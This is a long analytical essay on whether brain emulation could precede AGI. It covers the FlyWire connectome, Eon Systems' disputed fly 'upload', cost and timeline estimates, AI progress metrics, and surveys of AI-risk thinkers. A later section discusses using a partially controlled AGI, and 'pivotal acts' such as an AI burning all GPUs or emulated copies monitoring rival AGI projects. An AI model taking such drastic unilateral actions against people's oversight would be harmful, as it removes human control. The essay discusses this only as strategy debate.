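It is unclear how far the worm's example applies to larger brains. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, one reader argued that in a nervous system of 100 neurons each cell has its own specialized job, so a modeler has to get every one right. In a system of 100,000, he thought, neurons are more interchangeable and the wiring matters more. Another reader replied that brains tolerate random errors but may not tolerate the same error everywhere. A typical dose of LSD puts perhaps a millionth of a gram in the brain, yet it changes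 the whole system's behavior. A model that left out one chemical signal might work well until that signal was needed. The fruit fly offers a partial test of these two views.

### The fruit fly

In October 2024 a group of laboratories called the FlyWire Consortium published the complete wiring map of an adult female fruit fly's brain. The map has more than 50 million synapses and 139,255 neurons, over 400 times as many as the worm has. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that the work took six years and involved hundreds of scientists, several AI tools and human proofreaders around the world. Zanichelli and colleagues also list a 2025 map of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord.

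Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation built on the FlyWire map. Every neuron in it follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The map determines how strongly one neuron affects another. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, the model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs in order to start feeding. It produced similar results for grooming. Getting these results from the wiring and very crude neurons supports the expectation that wiring matters more in larger brains.

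But the test was narrow. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and that the model could not fly, sing, socialize or learn.

Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the 2024 model predicted the simulated fly's motor behavior with 95% accuracy. But the model had no body, so "motor behavior" can refer only to activity in the neurons involved in movement. The predictions Futurism quotes from the research paper are about which neurons respond to a taste and which are needed for feeding. At most, the figure measures how often the model correctly predicted parts of a few simple responses, not how much of a fly has been copied.

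The distinction mattered in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a startup that hopes to emulate a mouse and later a human, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Two days later, the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the project as "still very much a work-in-progress".

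*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons, of the kind that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translates it into an instruction such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". A separate body model, NeuroMechFly, carries out the instruction. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

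NeuroMechFly could already walk and groom before anyone connected it to a brain model. Eon did not simulate the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn a living fly's brain commands into coordinated steps. The post argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The glowing brain beside the fly came partly from a second model, of the visual system, which Eon described as "somewhat decorative".

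The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, makes the same criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). It argues that a body programmed to balance and step will turn almost any signal, even random numbers, into movement that looks like a fly's. The foundation would instead compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, for example by checking whether the model has the internal compass that neuroscientists have found in real flies.

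According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who leads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence and it had ignored him. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

Andregg replied to such criticism that uploading comes in degrees. The LessWrong post counters that if using real wiring makes a model a partial upload, then Shiu's model was already one, and so are many others that nobody calls uploads. Eon did join existing brain and body models in a working loop, which the post considers useful engineering. But the body model hides the brain model's mistakes, so the video adds almost nothing to the evidence in Shiu's 2024 paper about how well anyone can emulate a fly.

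### People, data and money

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) assesses the whole field, from the worm to the human brain. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even including neighboring specialties. Its five authors include Shiu, and it discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

They conclude that a lack of experimental data now limits emulation more than computers or algorithms do. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University showed how far hardware had come by simulating 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. But the researchers had no map of the connections between neurons in a human brain. They estimated the connections from a brain scan of one of the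 researchers, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

The missing data is of two kinds, and researchers are much further along with one than the other. Structure comes from dead tissue, which technicians can work on for as long as they like. Activity has to come from living animals. Schons gives the numbers needed to see how large this second problem is. The best experiments today record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 2 × 10⁷ measurements a second. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would require

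70 million × 200 = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ for a mouse, and

86 billion × 200 = 1.7 × 10¹³ for a human.

Recording capacity would have to grow about 700-fold to fully record a mouse brain and 860,000-fold to fully record a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or roughly fifteenfold per decade. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their work, gives a slower rate of about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If either trend continued, full recordings would be possible in 24 to 41 years for a mouse and in 50 to 85 years for a human. These projections may be optimistic, because light does not travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it.

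Schons therefore doesn't expect anyone to record a whole human brain before emulating one. He expects researchers to study small animals in which they can measure both structure and activity, learn to predict activity from structure, and apply the method to larger brains they can only scan. He calls this approach speculative and says surprisingly few people have explored it. Every early date for a human emulation depends on this approach working.

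Mapping the structure of brains has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mammals are harder because their neurons are larger and have more branches, and checking a single mouse neuron by hand can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading.

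Schons says he found emulation absurd when he read those figures. He changed his mind after Google released PATHFINDER, a program that he says cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million. Two other methods might save more. Expansion microscopy swells tissue until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of colors, making it easier to trace. Schons now estimates that the first mouse map would cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

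His estimates for complete emulations, as opposed to maps, are these:

- A fly or a young zebrafish would take three to eight years and cost about $100 million.
- A mouse would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s.
- A human would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s.

He calls the budgets and dates for the mouse and the human optimistic, and says they depend on success with a small brain. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His range for the first human emulation is therefore the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

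The budget for emulating a human brain also assumes that prices keep falling. Schons calculates that even with automated proofreading, the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage, which is more than he allows for the entire emulation.

The Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, gave similar dates in May 2026, saying that a human emulation was "likely a few decades away". This is not independent support for the 2025 report, because one of the institute's investigators, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote it.

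The human emulation Schons describes is also less than what the AI risk debate meant by "emulation". He expects the first one to be a generic human brain model that combines data from many people and has nobody's memories or personality. He considers copying a particular person a further and more speculative step.

### AI over the same years

Several groups now publish measures of AI progress of a kind that Sandberg and Bostrom lacked in 2008. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this length the system's time horizon. Most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected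 its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, later estimated a doubling time of about four months, based on tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. At the growth rates above, brain recording has doubled every two and a half to four years. The units differ, and nobody knows how many more doublings either field needs, but the AI horizon has been doubling several times for each doubling in brain recording.

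AI has made similar progress in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems written to be hard for AI, which the research group Epoch AI sorts into tiers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%, scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections alone could not explain so large a rise.

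AI systems still fail at some of the work they would need to do to replace researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A long time horizon on well-defined software tasks therefore doesn't mean that an AI system can match people at most cognitive work.

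| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Largest complete wiring map | Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | Male fruit fly, whole brain and nerve cord (2025) |
| Cost of mapping one neuron | About $16,500 (1986) | About $100, in small animals (2025) |
| Neurons imaged at once | A few thousand (2008) | About 1 million, in mice (2025) |
| Animals fully emulated | None (2008) | None (2026) |
| AI: length of task completed half the time | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
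| AI: best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

### Whether emulation slipped or AI sped up

Neuroscientists can image hundreds of times as many cells at once as in 2008, and mapping a neuron costs a small fraction of what it did. People sometimes explain the loss of interest in emulation by saying that neuroscience fell behind, but these measurements don't support that explanation if it means that neuroscience stalled.

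The forecasts for human emulation have not moved later either. Over 18 years, careful estimates have stayed around mid-century or somewhat later. The 2008 roadmap suggested that emulation might be possible before mid-century. In Sandberg's 2014 simulation, the median date among successful runs was 2064, with the middle half between 2053 and 2080. Schons's optimistic date falls before that range, and his later dates span it and extend past 2080.

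But Sandberg's estimate was for a one-to-one model of a human brain, while Schons's was for a generic one. Neither estimated the probability that emulation would ever succeed, since both assumed that some difficult step would work. Any date Schons gave for copying a particular person would have to be later, and so either closer to Sandberg's median or beyond it. His date for a generic model is therefore poor evidence that emulation has come closer, and it doesn't clearly indicate a delay either.

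In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, as Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts, but no one has produced a faithful one. Emulation of the worm, which should have been the easiest case, is also unfinished. These failures don't put the field behind Sandberg's forecast, which allowed serious work on large-scale scanning to begin as late as 2044. The US National Institutes of Health started a program in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be able to map a whole one by 2033.

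The estimated date for emulation has hardly moved, but the obstacle has changed. In most of Sandberg's runs, computing was the last requirement to be met. The 2025 assessment puts the difficulty in the data and in working out how neurons behave, which Sandberg thought nobody could forecast. The current estimate is therefore less reliable than a projection of computer prices would be.

In the original forecast, emulation was the more predictable technology. AI is now more predictable in some respects, because some measures of its progress double in months, while Zanichelli and colleagues report that emulation has no agreed standard for judging success. People could argue over whether Eon's fly was an upload because nobody had settled what would count as one.

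Current forecasts for AI vary widely. As of July 2026, the Metaculus community forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. The 2026 memo on emulation forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with little overlap with the dates for emulation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a much later median of 2050 among its experts, assuming that AGI arrives this century. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

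That median and Schons's optimistic date put AI and a generic brain model at about the same time, but this pairs a cautious forecast for AI with a hopeful one for emulation. The institute says recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. If Schons's unfavorable range is right, a generic brain model would arrive decades after AI even on the cautious forecast, and a copy of a particular person would come later still.

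According to the memo, spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI. Investment on AI's scale would bring emulation meaningfully closer, in the memo's assessment, but is unlikely before AGI arrives. Schons is also skeptical that AI will speed up the whole process, because much of the work is preparing, staining and imaging tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

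## When opinion shifted and what explains it

Among people worried about AI risk, support for the three claims about emulation fell at different times. Between about 2010 and 2014, specialists turned against claim (c), that someone should push for emulation. Claim (a), that emulation would come first, was already a minority view in 2011 and lost more support as AI progress sped up. Claim (b), that the world would be safer if emulation came first, has lost the least support.

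The evidence for these dates is thin. FHI researchers ran two small surveys between 2011 and 2013, and nobody seems to have repeated their questions about routes to AGI. The rest of the evidence comes from emails, forum comments, essays and a few institutional statements. These show what one person thought on one date, and often why. But people who choose to write about emulation are not a random sample of people who worry about AI.

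### The surveys of 2011 and 2012–13

In January 2011 FHI held a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. The program lists three consecutive talks (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011). Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke about using machine learning to build AGI. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes emulation, spoke about moving minds to other hardware, and Yudkowsky explained why Friendly AI is "not that simple".

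Thirty-five people, about 41% of those at the conference, filled in a questionnaire, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. One question was how similar the first machine of human ability would be to a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered it, 8 chose extremely close to biology, meaning emulation; 12 chose substantially inspired by biology; and 12 chose completely artificial, with the machine related to the brain as a plane is to a bird.

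This question is the most direct measure on record of belief in claim (a). Three-quarters of the respondents expected something other than emulation to come first, even though the meeting was hosted by the institute that had published the emulation roadmap. But the three answers were statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so emulation was not a fringe choice among the respondents.

Respondents could also name a milestone that would mean human-level machine intelligence was at most five years away. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulating a brain, usually that of a mouse, dog or monkey. Other answers included winning a formal debate and building an AI that does AI research as well as a person.

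Emulation also seemed likely to arrive at about the same time as AI. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2050, and the 2008 roadmap had suggested that emulation might be possible before mid-century. Few expected AI to advance quickly. The survey asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the respondents had selected themselves and that some had come in groups and probably shared opinions.

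The often-quoted contrast between 46% and 0% comes from the second survey. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Overall, 29% chose emulation, the same share as evolutionary algorithms, while 48% chose cognitive science, the most popular option.

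Müller and Bostrom therefore did not measure claim (a). A respondent could tick emulation because working toward it would yield useful knowledge, while expecting another kind of machine to arrive first. So the 46% and the 25% from Oxford do not contradict each other.

The AGI group consisted of attendees of two conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Of these 111 people, 72 responded, and about 33 of them ticked emulation. Another group consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 responded and none ticked emulation. The remaining groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of a Greek association of AI researchers. By subtraction, about 23% of the respondents in these groups ticked it. If the most cited authors had shared that rate, the chance that none of the 29 would tick emulation is about 1 in 2,000, so this result is unlikely to be due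 to chance.

Several things probably contributed to the difference. The AGI attendees had chosen to work toward general intelligence, while Müller and Bostrom describe most AI research as focused on specific problems and distant from the study of the mind. FHI hosted the Oxford conferences, and its staff had been discussing emulation for years. The AGI group was also the most worried about AI's long-run impact, giving a mean probability of 24% to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the cited authors. People who feared AI had more reason to have thought about emulation.

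Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on any other option, including algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, which 42% ticked overall, so the cited authors were not dismissing brain science in general. The zero shows that they did not expect emulation to play a part in AI's progress, but not that they thought it impossible. Some may have considered it feasible but regarded it as another field's work.

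Expecting slow AI progress does not explain why the AGI attendees favored emulation. The approaches respondents ticked had no relevant correlation with the dates they predicted, and the AGI group's median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, ten years earlier than the cited authors'. The ingredients of today's deep learning systems did not stand out. Neural networks were ticked by 40% of respondents, faster hardware by 37% and large datasets by 36%.

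The closest later measurement is Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey, whose respondents thought the first conscious computer system was more likely to be a machine learning system than a brain simulation. The survey can't show a trend, because anyone who doubts that machine learning systems can be conscious will favor brain simulation regardless of when they expect each technology to arrive.

### What people said, and when

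The most prominent public discussion of emulation took place at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. *Reason* magazine put attendance at about 900 and reported that one way to make AI friendly to people is to build it on top of uploaded brains. *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a blog post from later that month, describes Sandberg's account of the discussion of two "somewhat competing routes", emulation and AGI. Salamon took the informal poll on claim (b) among workshop participants at the same event.

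Doubts about claim (c) already existed. In a LessWrong comment from around 2010, Shulman reported the tentative agreement on claim (b) at the Singularity Institute and FHI, but treated where extra effort would do the most good as a separate question. He wrote that safety theory for AI might need a long head start that institutions for emulations do not, or the reverse. Neuroscience done for emulation might produce powerful AI first, a concern he credited to Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind. And a technology that gives little warning might deserve more early attention, because fewer people will prepare for it. Shulman presented these as open problems and did not conclude where the extra effort should go.

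In *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a June 2011 email to a futurist mailing list, Sandberg was more definite about claim (b). He wrote that "most of our conclusions" favored an uploading-driven transition as more survivable, and called his argument a loose summary of two or three years of discussion at FHI and the Singularity Institute. The agreement therefore dates to roughly 2008 to 2011.

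Sandberg's argument depended on the risk of a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion faster than society can react to. In that case a single system would probably direct most of the future, and its designers would have to know which goals are safe and build them in without mistakes. He thought emulations could not improve themselves so abruptly, because the brain is messy and takes a lot of computing power to emulate. Many emulations with ordinary human motives would therefore share power, and society could control them with laws and markets, as it controls unreliable people now.

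He added that he thought a slow takeoff much more likely, and that AI would then be much safer too, since people would have time to notice and correct bad motives. So even in 2011, one of emulation's leading supporters valued it largely as protection against a fast takeoff, which he considered less likely. He was replying to Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had reached the opposite conclusion. Loosemore thought that designers could control an AI's motives but that nobody could control those of an unmodified upload.

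The 2011 workshop then advised against speeding up emulation. A comment addressed to the essayist Gwern Branwen, apparently by a participant in the workshops held after that year's Summit, shows that this advice had little to do with claim (b). According to the writer, the main surprise was that "literally everyone" wished uploads could come before AGI. But nobody could see how to develop uploads without producing neuromorphic AI first.

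Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, gave the institute's answer to Dai in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. He added that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk and a paper he wrote with Salamon had already explicitly recommended against speeding up de novo AI. He remained interested in emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions that by 2014 he had interviewed Koene and Hayworth about which research projects would bring it closer.

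Yudkowsky's position on claim (a) hardly changed. When he debated Hanson in 2008, he already expected programmed AI to come before emulation. He and his institute saw emulation as something to wish for. A comment by someone in this circle describes the Singularity Institute and FHI as agreeing on "at least wistfully wishing" that uploads would come first.

Bostrom became more cautious in print. In 2011, Sandberg had hoped that much of the case for emulation would appear in formal form in Bostrom's coming book. *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the case along with the objections, and Bostrom concluded that the effect on the total risk was unclear. Eth also became more cautious. In 2013, he and his co-authors judged that emulation would most likely become possible by 2063 and that people would use it for moderately cooperative ends. By 2017, he supported speeding it up only if doing so did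 not also favor neuromorphic AI.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has a short profile called *Whole brain emulation*. The profile is undated but recommends an essay from 2021. 80,000 Hours lists emulation as "sometimes recommended", one step below its main priorities. It is reasonably confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but it isn't sure that speeding up the technology would be good. It concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if the risk from other forms of AI is high and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come before them.

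Many people in the field would accept the condition about risk, but very few would now accept the condition about timing. The profile therefore leaves the question open in principle but gives most of its readers a reason to work on something else. Its list of considerations comes from Bostrom's book, so it is not an independent assessment.

In 2023 Byrnes wrote that people concerned about AI risk, himself included, had traditionally seen emulation before AGI as "desirable but unrealistic", and cited the 2011 workshop as an example. He was more hopeful in the same post. After talking to someone in the field, he thought a complete wiring map of a human brain might exist in the 2030s if all went well. He thought that if the maps were finished before anyone understood the brain's learning algorithms, brain-like AI would still come first, but perhaps by a short enough margin that a secretive and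 lucky project could have a few years with emulations alone.

Byrnes also listed reasons why the margin might be long. Engineers might have to convert a person's memories into a format that suits computer chips, possibly losing some, and might need data that no wiring map contains. An adult mind also fits one particular body and might adapt poorly to another. He supports mapping brains whether or not emulation comes first, because he wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks produce human social instincts, before they understand the cortex. He expects wiring maps to help much more with those two regions than with the cortex.

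Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) claimed that nobody had comprehensively evaluated emulation since the 2008 roadmap. Its organizers thought recent acceleration in AI made a new evaluation timely, because software copied from a human brain might be aligned with human values from the start.

Schons first heard people seriously discuss running a brain on a computer in 2023, and he studied the subject mainly to limit the harm from advanced AI. He thought AI models might act more in line with human values if people could transfer thought and behavior from their own brains into them. In 2026 he wrote that he was "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development", though he had become much more confident that emulation is feasible. He now gives other reasons to want it, such as running some experiments on a computer before trying them on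 living subjects, learning how brains solve problems, and studying how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness.

His reason doesn't clearly support his conclusion. Faster AI progress makes emulation less likely to arrive in time, but it doesn't make a copied brain less humane. He may have meant that emulation would come too late to help, or that AI had developed so differently from brains that nobody could expect to add human values to it this way.

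| Date | Who | Emulation first? (a) | Safer? (b) | Push for it? (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Hanson | Yes | Did not compare it with AI | Yes, for a more gradual change |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | No | Wished for it, by his circle's account | Not stated |
| About 2010 | Shulman | Uncertain | Probably | Unclear |
| June 2011 | Sandberg | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| August 2011 | Salamon | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain that it would work |
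| Late 2011 | Singularity Institute workshop | No, neuromorphic AI first | Widely wished for | No |
| 2014 | Bostrom | No firm forecast | Unclear overall | Mostly no |
| 2017 | Eth | Not stated | Yes | Only if it does not help neuromorphic AI |
| 2023 | Byrnes | Very unlikely | Yes | Map brains, for other reasons too |
| 2023 | Foresight Institute | Not stated | Potentially | Worth another look |
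| After 2020 | 80,000 Hours | Only if other AI is slower | Uncertain | Only on two conditions |
| 2026 | Schons | Late 2040s at the earliest | Less sure than before | Yes, mainly for science and medicine |

Only Hanson's entry is a plain yes to claim (a), and it is the oldest.

### Spill-over and the pace of AI

Between about 2010 and 2014 the specialists abandoned claim (c) but kept claim (b), as we would expect if the spill-over argument caused the change. Shulman raised the concern before the 2011 workshop, the workshop adopted it, and Bostrom and Eth both made it central. The comment to Branwen gives spill-over as the reason people who wanted emulation were not pursuing it. Deep learning cannot have caused this first change, because the neural network that started the boom won its image-recognition contest in the autumn of 2012, a year after the workshop.

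But someone who fully believed the argument would try to discourage emulation research as dangerous, and few people have done so apart from the recent essay on net harm. Most stopped discussing emulation, which is easier to explain if they thought it was too far away to matter. Spill-over also doesn't explain why none of the cited AI authors chose emulation, since an approach that feeds knowledge to AI developers is one that "might contribute".

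The pace of AI better explains the later indifference. In 2011, AI and emulation seemed likely to arrive at about the same time, one of the conditions under which Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense. The Metaculus forecast of July 2026 for the first general AI system is about 18 years earlier than the Oxford respondents' median, though the definitions differ, and about 15 years earlier than even Schons's optimistic date for emulation.

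If this explanation is right, people should have lost hope in claims (a) and (c), kept their opinion of claim (b), and given timing as their reason. Schons mentions the speed of AI. The 2026 memo on emulation and AGI concludes that their likely dates barely overlap. Byrnes calls it unrealistic, but not undesirable, to get emulation first.

Byrnes is also the best counterexample. He expects language models to stop improving before they can radically transform the world, so their recent progress can't be why he thinks brain-like AI will arrive before emulation. Around 2010, long before the boom, a few forum users were equally sure that emulation wouldn't come first. One called the discussions of emulation "surreal" and asked for the best case that it had much of a chance against engineered AI. So AI progress probably spread an opinion that some people already held for other reasons.

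Faster AI progress can also increase interest in emulation. The organizers of Foresight Institute's workshop returned to the idea because AI was accelerating. People who think that dangerous AI is close and that no one knows how to control it may find a remote chance at a safer route more attractive than they did when there seemed to be plenty of time. This effect seems to have been confined to a small group.

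### The worm, the newcomers and the language models

Slow progress on emulating the roundworm does not seem to explain the shift. If it had changed minds by making emulation look harder than the roadmap assumed, forecasts for human emulation should have moved later, and people should have mentioned the worm when they changed their minds. The forecasts did not move. The delay was also plain by 2009, when the worm's complete wiring map was 23 years old and emulation was near the height of its popularity in AI risk circles. 80,000 Hours still presents the worm as a benefit, arguing that emulating it first would warn people that human emulation was coming.

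Researchers' forty-year failure to emulate a worm with 300 neurons may also have given people with no settled opinion an easy reason to stop thinking about emulating a human brain with 86 billion. Few people would write a post about that, so the effect could be larger than the written record suggests. But the failure can't explain why people who knew the details, such as Schons, became more optimistic about emulation while becoming less hopeful about its use for AI safety.

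The arrival of newcomers trained in machine learning is a harder explanation to test, because it could have changed average opinion without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 46 people in a community of 100 rate emulation highly, the same share as in the AGI group. If 900 people join who, like the cited authors, do not rate it highly, the share falls from 46% to 4.6% (the community sizes are invented). Work on AI risk has grown many times over since 2013, and much of it now consists of experiments on machine learning systems.

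This explanation fits the named individuals. Sandberg, Shulman and Salamon did not publicly reverse themselves in any of the statements above, and Yudkowsky never believed claim (a). But the evidence for it is a comparison between two groups that differed in age, career and fear of AI as well as in training. Sandberg and Bostrom also compared the 2011 answers of philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and other respondents, and found no significant difference in the type of machine they expected first. With 35 questionnaires divided among four groups, only a very large difference would have shown up. No one has asked today's AI safety researchers about emulation and compared their answers by background, so the size of this effect is unknown.

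Language models might also have replaced emulation as a source of human-likeness, because they learn about human values from human writing. In 2011, Sandberg assumed that designers would have to choose an AI's goals and build them in correctly. If this change in the technology explains the change in opinion, people should have begun to doubt claim (b) after about 2020 and cited language models when they did.

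The 2026 LessWrong post comparing emulated humans with AI systems is one clear case, since it doubts claim (b) partly for this reason, but others are hard to find. Schons observes that language models can finish a sentence as a person would and increasingly imitate other human behavior, but he says this to explain why they are not brain simulators, and he bases his doubts on the speed of AI. The organizers of the 2023 Foresight Institute workshop still argued, after language models were in wide use, that emulations would be aligned because they came from human brains. Loosemore rejected claim (b) in 2011, when he had no language models to point to.

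In discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum, some people who favor a worldwide halt to powerful AI include uploading among the things the halt should allow time to develop. They accept that emulation will not arrive before powerful AI at the current pace, and they want a halt to change that. Their position further suggests that language models did not remove the reason to prefer emulation, since there would otherwise be little point in wanting it during a pause.

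## Emulation as something advanced AI might build

Most people who now discuss emulation in connection with AI risk expect it to arrive after human-level AI, because they expect AI systems to do much of the research it requires. If they are right, emulation will come too late to spare humanity its first encounter with de novo AI. At best, it could help in the period between early, limited AI and the much more powerful systems that follow.

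### Using a limited AI to upload researchers

Near the end of her 2011 talk, Salamon suggested that a "partially controlled AGI system" might produce emulations, which might then produce a more sophisticated AGI. Under this plan, people wouldn't need to develop emulation before AGI, but they would need to build an AI that is good enough at neuroscience to copy a brain and still does what its makers want.

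The idea came up again in June 2022, during an argument about "pivotal acts". Critch used the term in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* for a single act large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. Yudkowsky's standard example was an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. A commenter who agreed that humanity would probably need a pivotal act proposed a less destructive one, which was to use AGI to build fast, accurate emulations and then run thousands of copies of the best human thinkers. The copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything went badly wrong.

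Critch wrote the post to argue against leaving such a task to one institution. He thought a laboratory that planned to burn everyone's chips would frighten its rivals into moving faster and have to hire people willing to break laws and cross borders. A laboratory that planned to watch all its competitors with thousands of fast copies of its own staff might frighten them nearly as much.

Another difficulty is how capable the AI has to be. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky's view that no task is both weak enough to be safe for an AI to perform and powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI. In a LessWrong discussion, a contributor suspected that an AI able to do the neuroscience for uploading would have to be "pretty general". One way around this, proposed in the same discussion, is for a limited AGI to build a nanotechnological system that learns to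 copy living tissue without damaging it, starting with tissue from outside the brain or with very small brains. People would then use that system, without the AGI, on larger and larger animals and finally on humans. This would keep the AI away from human minds, but it relies on a technology that nobody has.

### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, brought the idea to a wider audience in 2021. In essays for the *"Most Important Century" Series* on his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote about "digital people", detailed computer simulations of people in virtual surroundings. The essays are mostly about the consequences, in which Karnofsky saw both great promise and great danger. Copies of skilled workers could make an economy grow extremely fast, and social scientists could run experiments on copies of the same person. Whoever controlled the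 virtual surroundings could also make a society's rules almost impossible to change.

Much of this resembles Hanson's economy of emulations, but the cause is different. In Hanson's account, neuroscientists produce the first emulations and rapid growth follows. Karnofsky thought the most likely way for this century to become the most important ever was for advanced AI to bring explosive growth and scientific progress. Digital people are one possible result of that progress. His case therefore depends on AI being able to shorten decades of brain research to a few years, rather than on the current pace of neuroscience.

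### Why an AI could not do it overnight

The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation and the AI transition gives numerical estimates for that last step. Pulse Augur, an AI news aggregator, lists the memo's author under the username djbinder. He drew mainly on the 2025 assessment by Zanichelli and colleagues. He says that the ideas are his and that he heavily edited the main text while working with the language model Claude. He adds that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which are less polished.

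The appendices contain most of the detailed calculations on laboratory work and chips, and at least one is wrong. In that calculation, technicians cut the brain into blocks one millimeter wide and swell each block to sixteen times its original width for expansion microscopy. The appendix gives the swollen width as 16 centimeters, but it should be 1.6, so the laboratory would handle about 27 liters of gel at a time instead of 27 cubic meters. The mistake makes the job look harder than it is and doesn't affect the memo's conclusions, but it is a reason to check the other figures.

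Suppose AGI arrived tomorrow and people could direct it. It could take over proofreading, which at recent rates would need about 300 billion hours of human work for one brain. It could also design better experiments and write better software. But some steps consist of waiting for cells to grow or chemicals to soak into tissue, and the memo estimates how long they would take:

| Step | Shortest (months) | Longest (months) |
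|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 | 12 |
| Scanning, emulating and checking a mouse | 2 | 4 |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2 | 4 |
| Total, one after another | 7 | 20 |

The first step is slow because neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. Researchers would need at least two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them, and possibly four.

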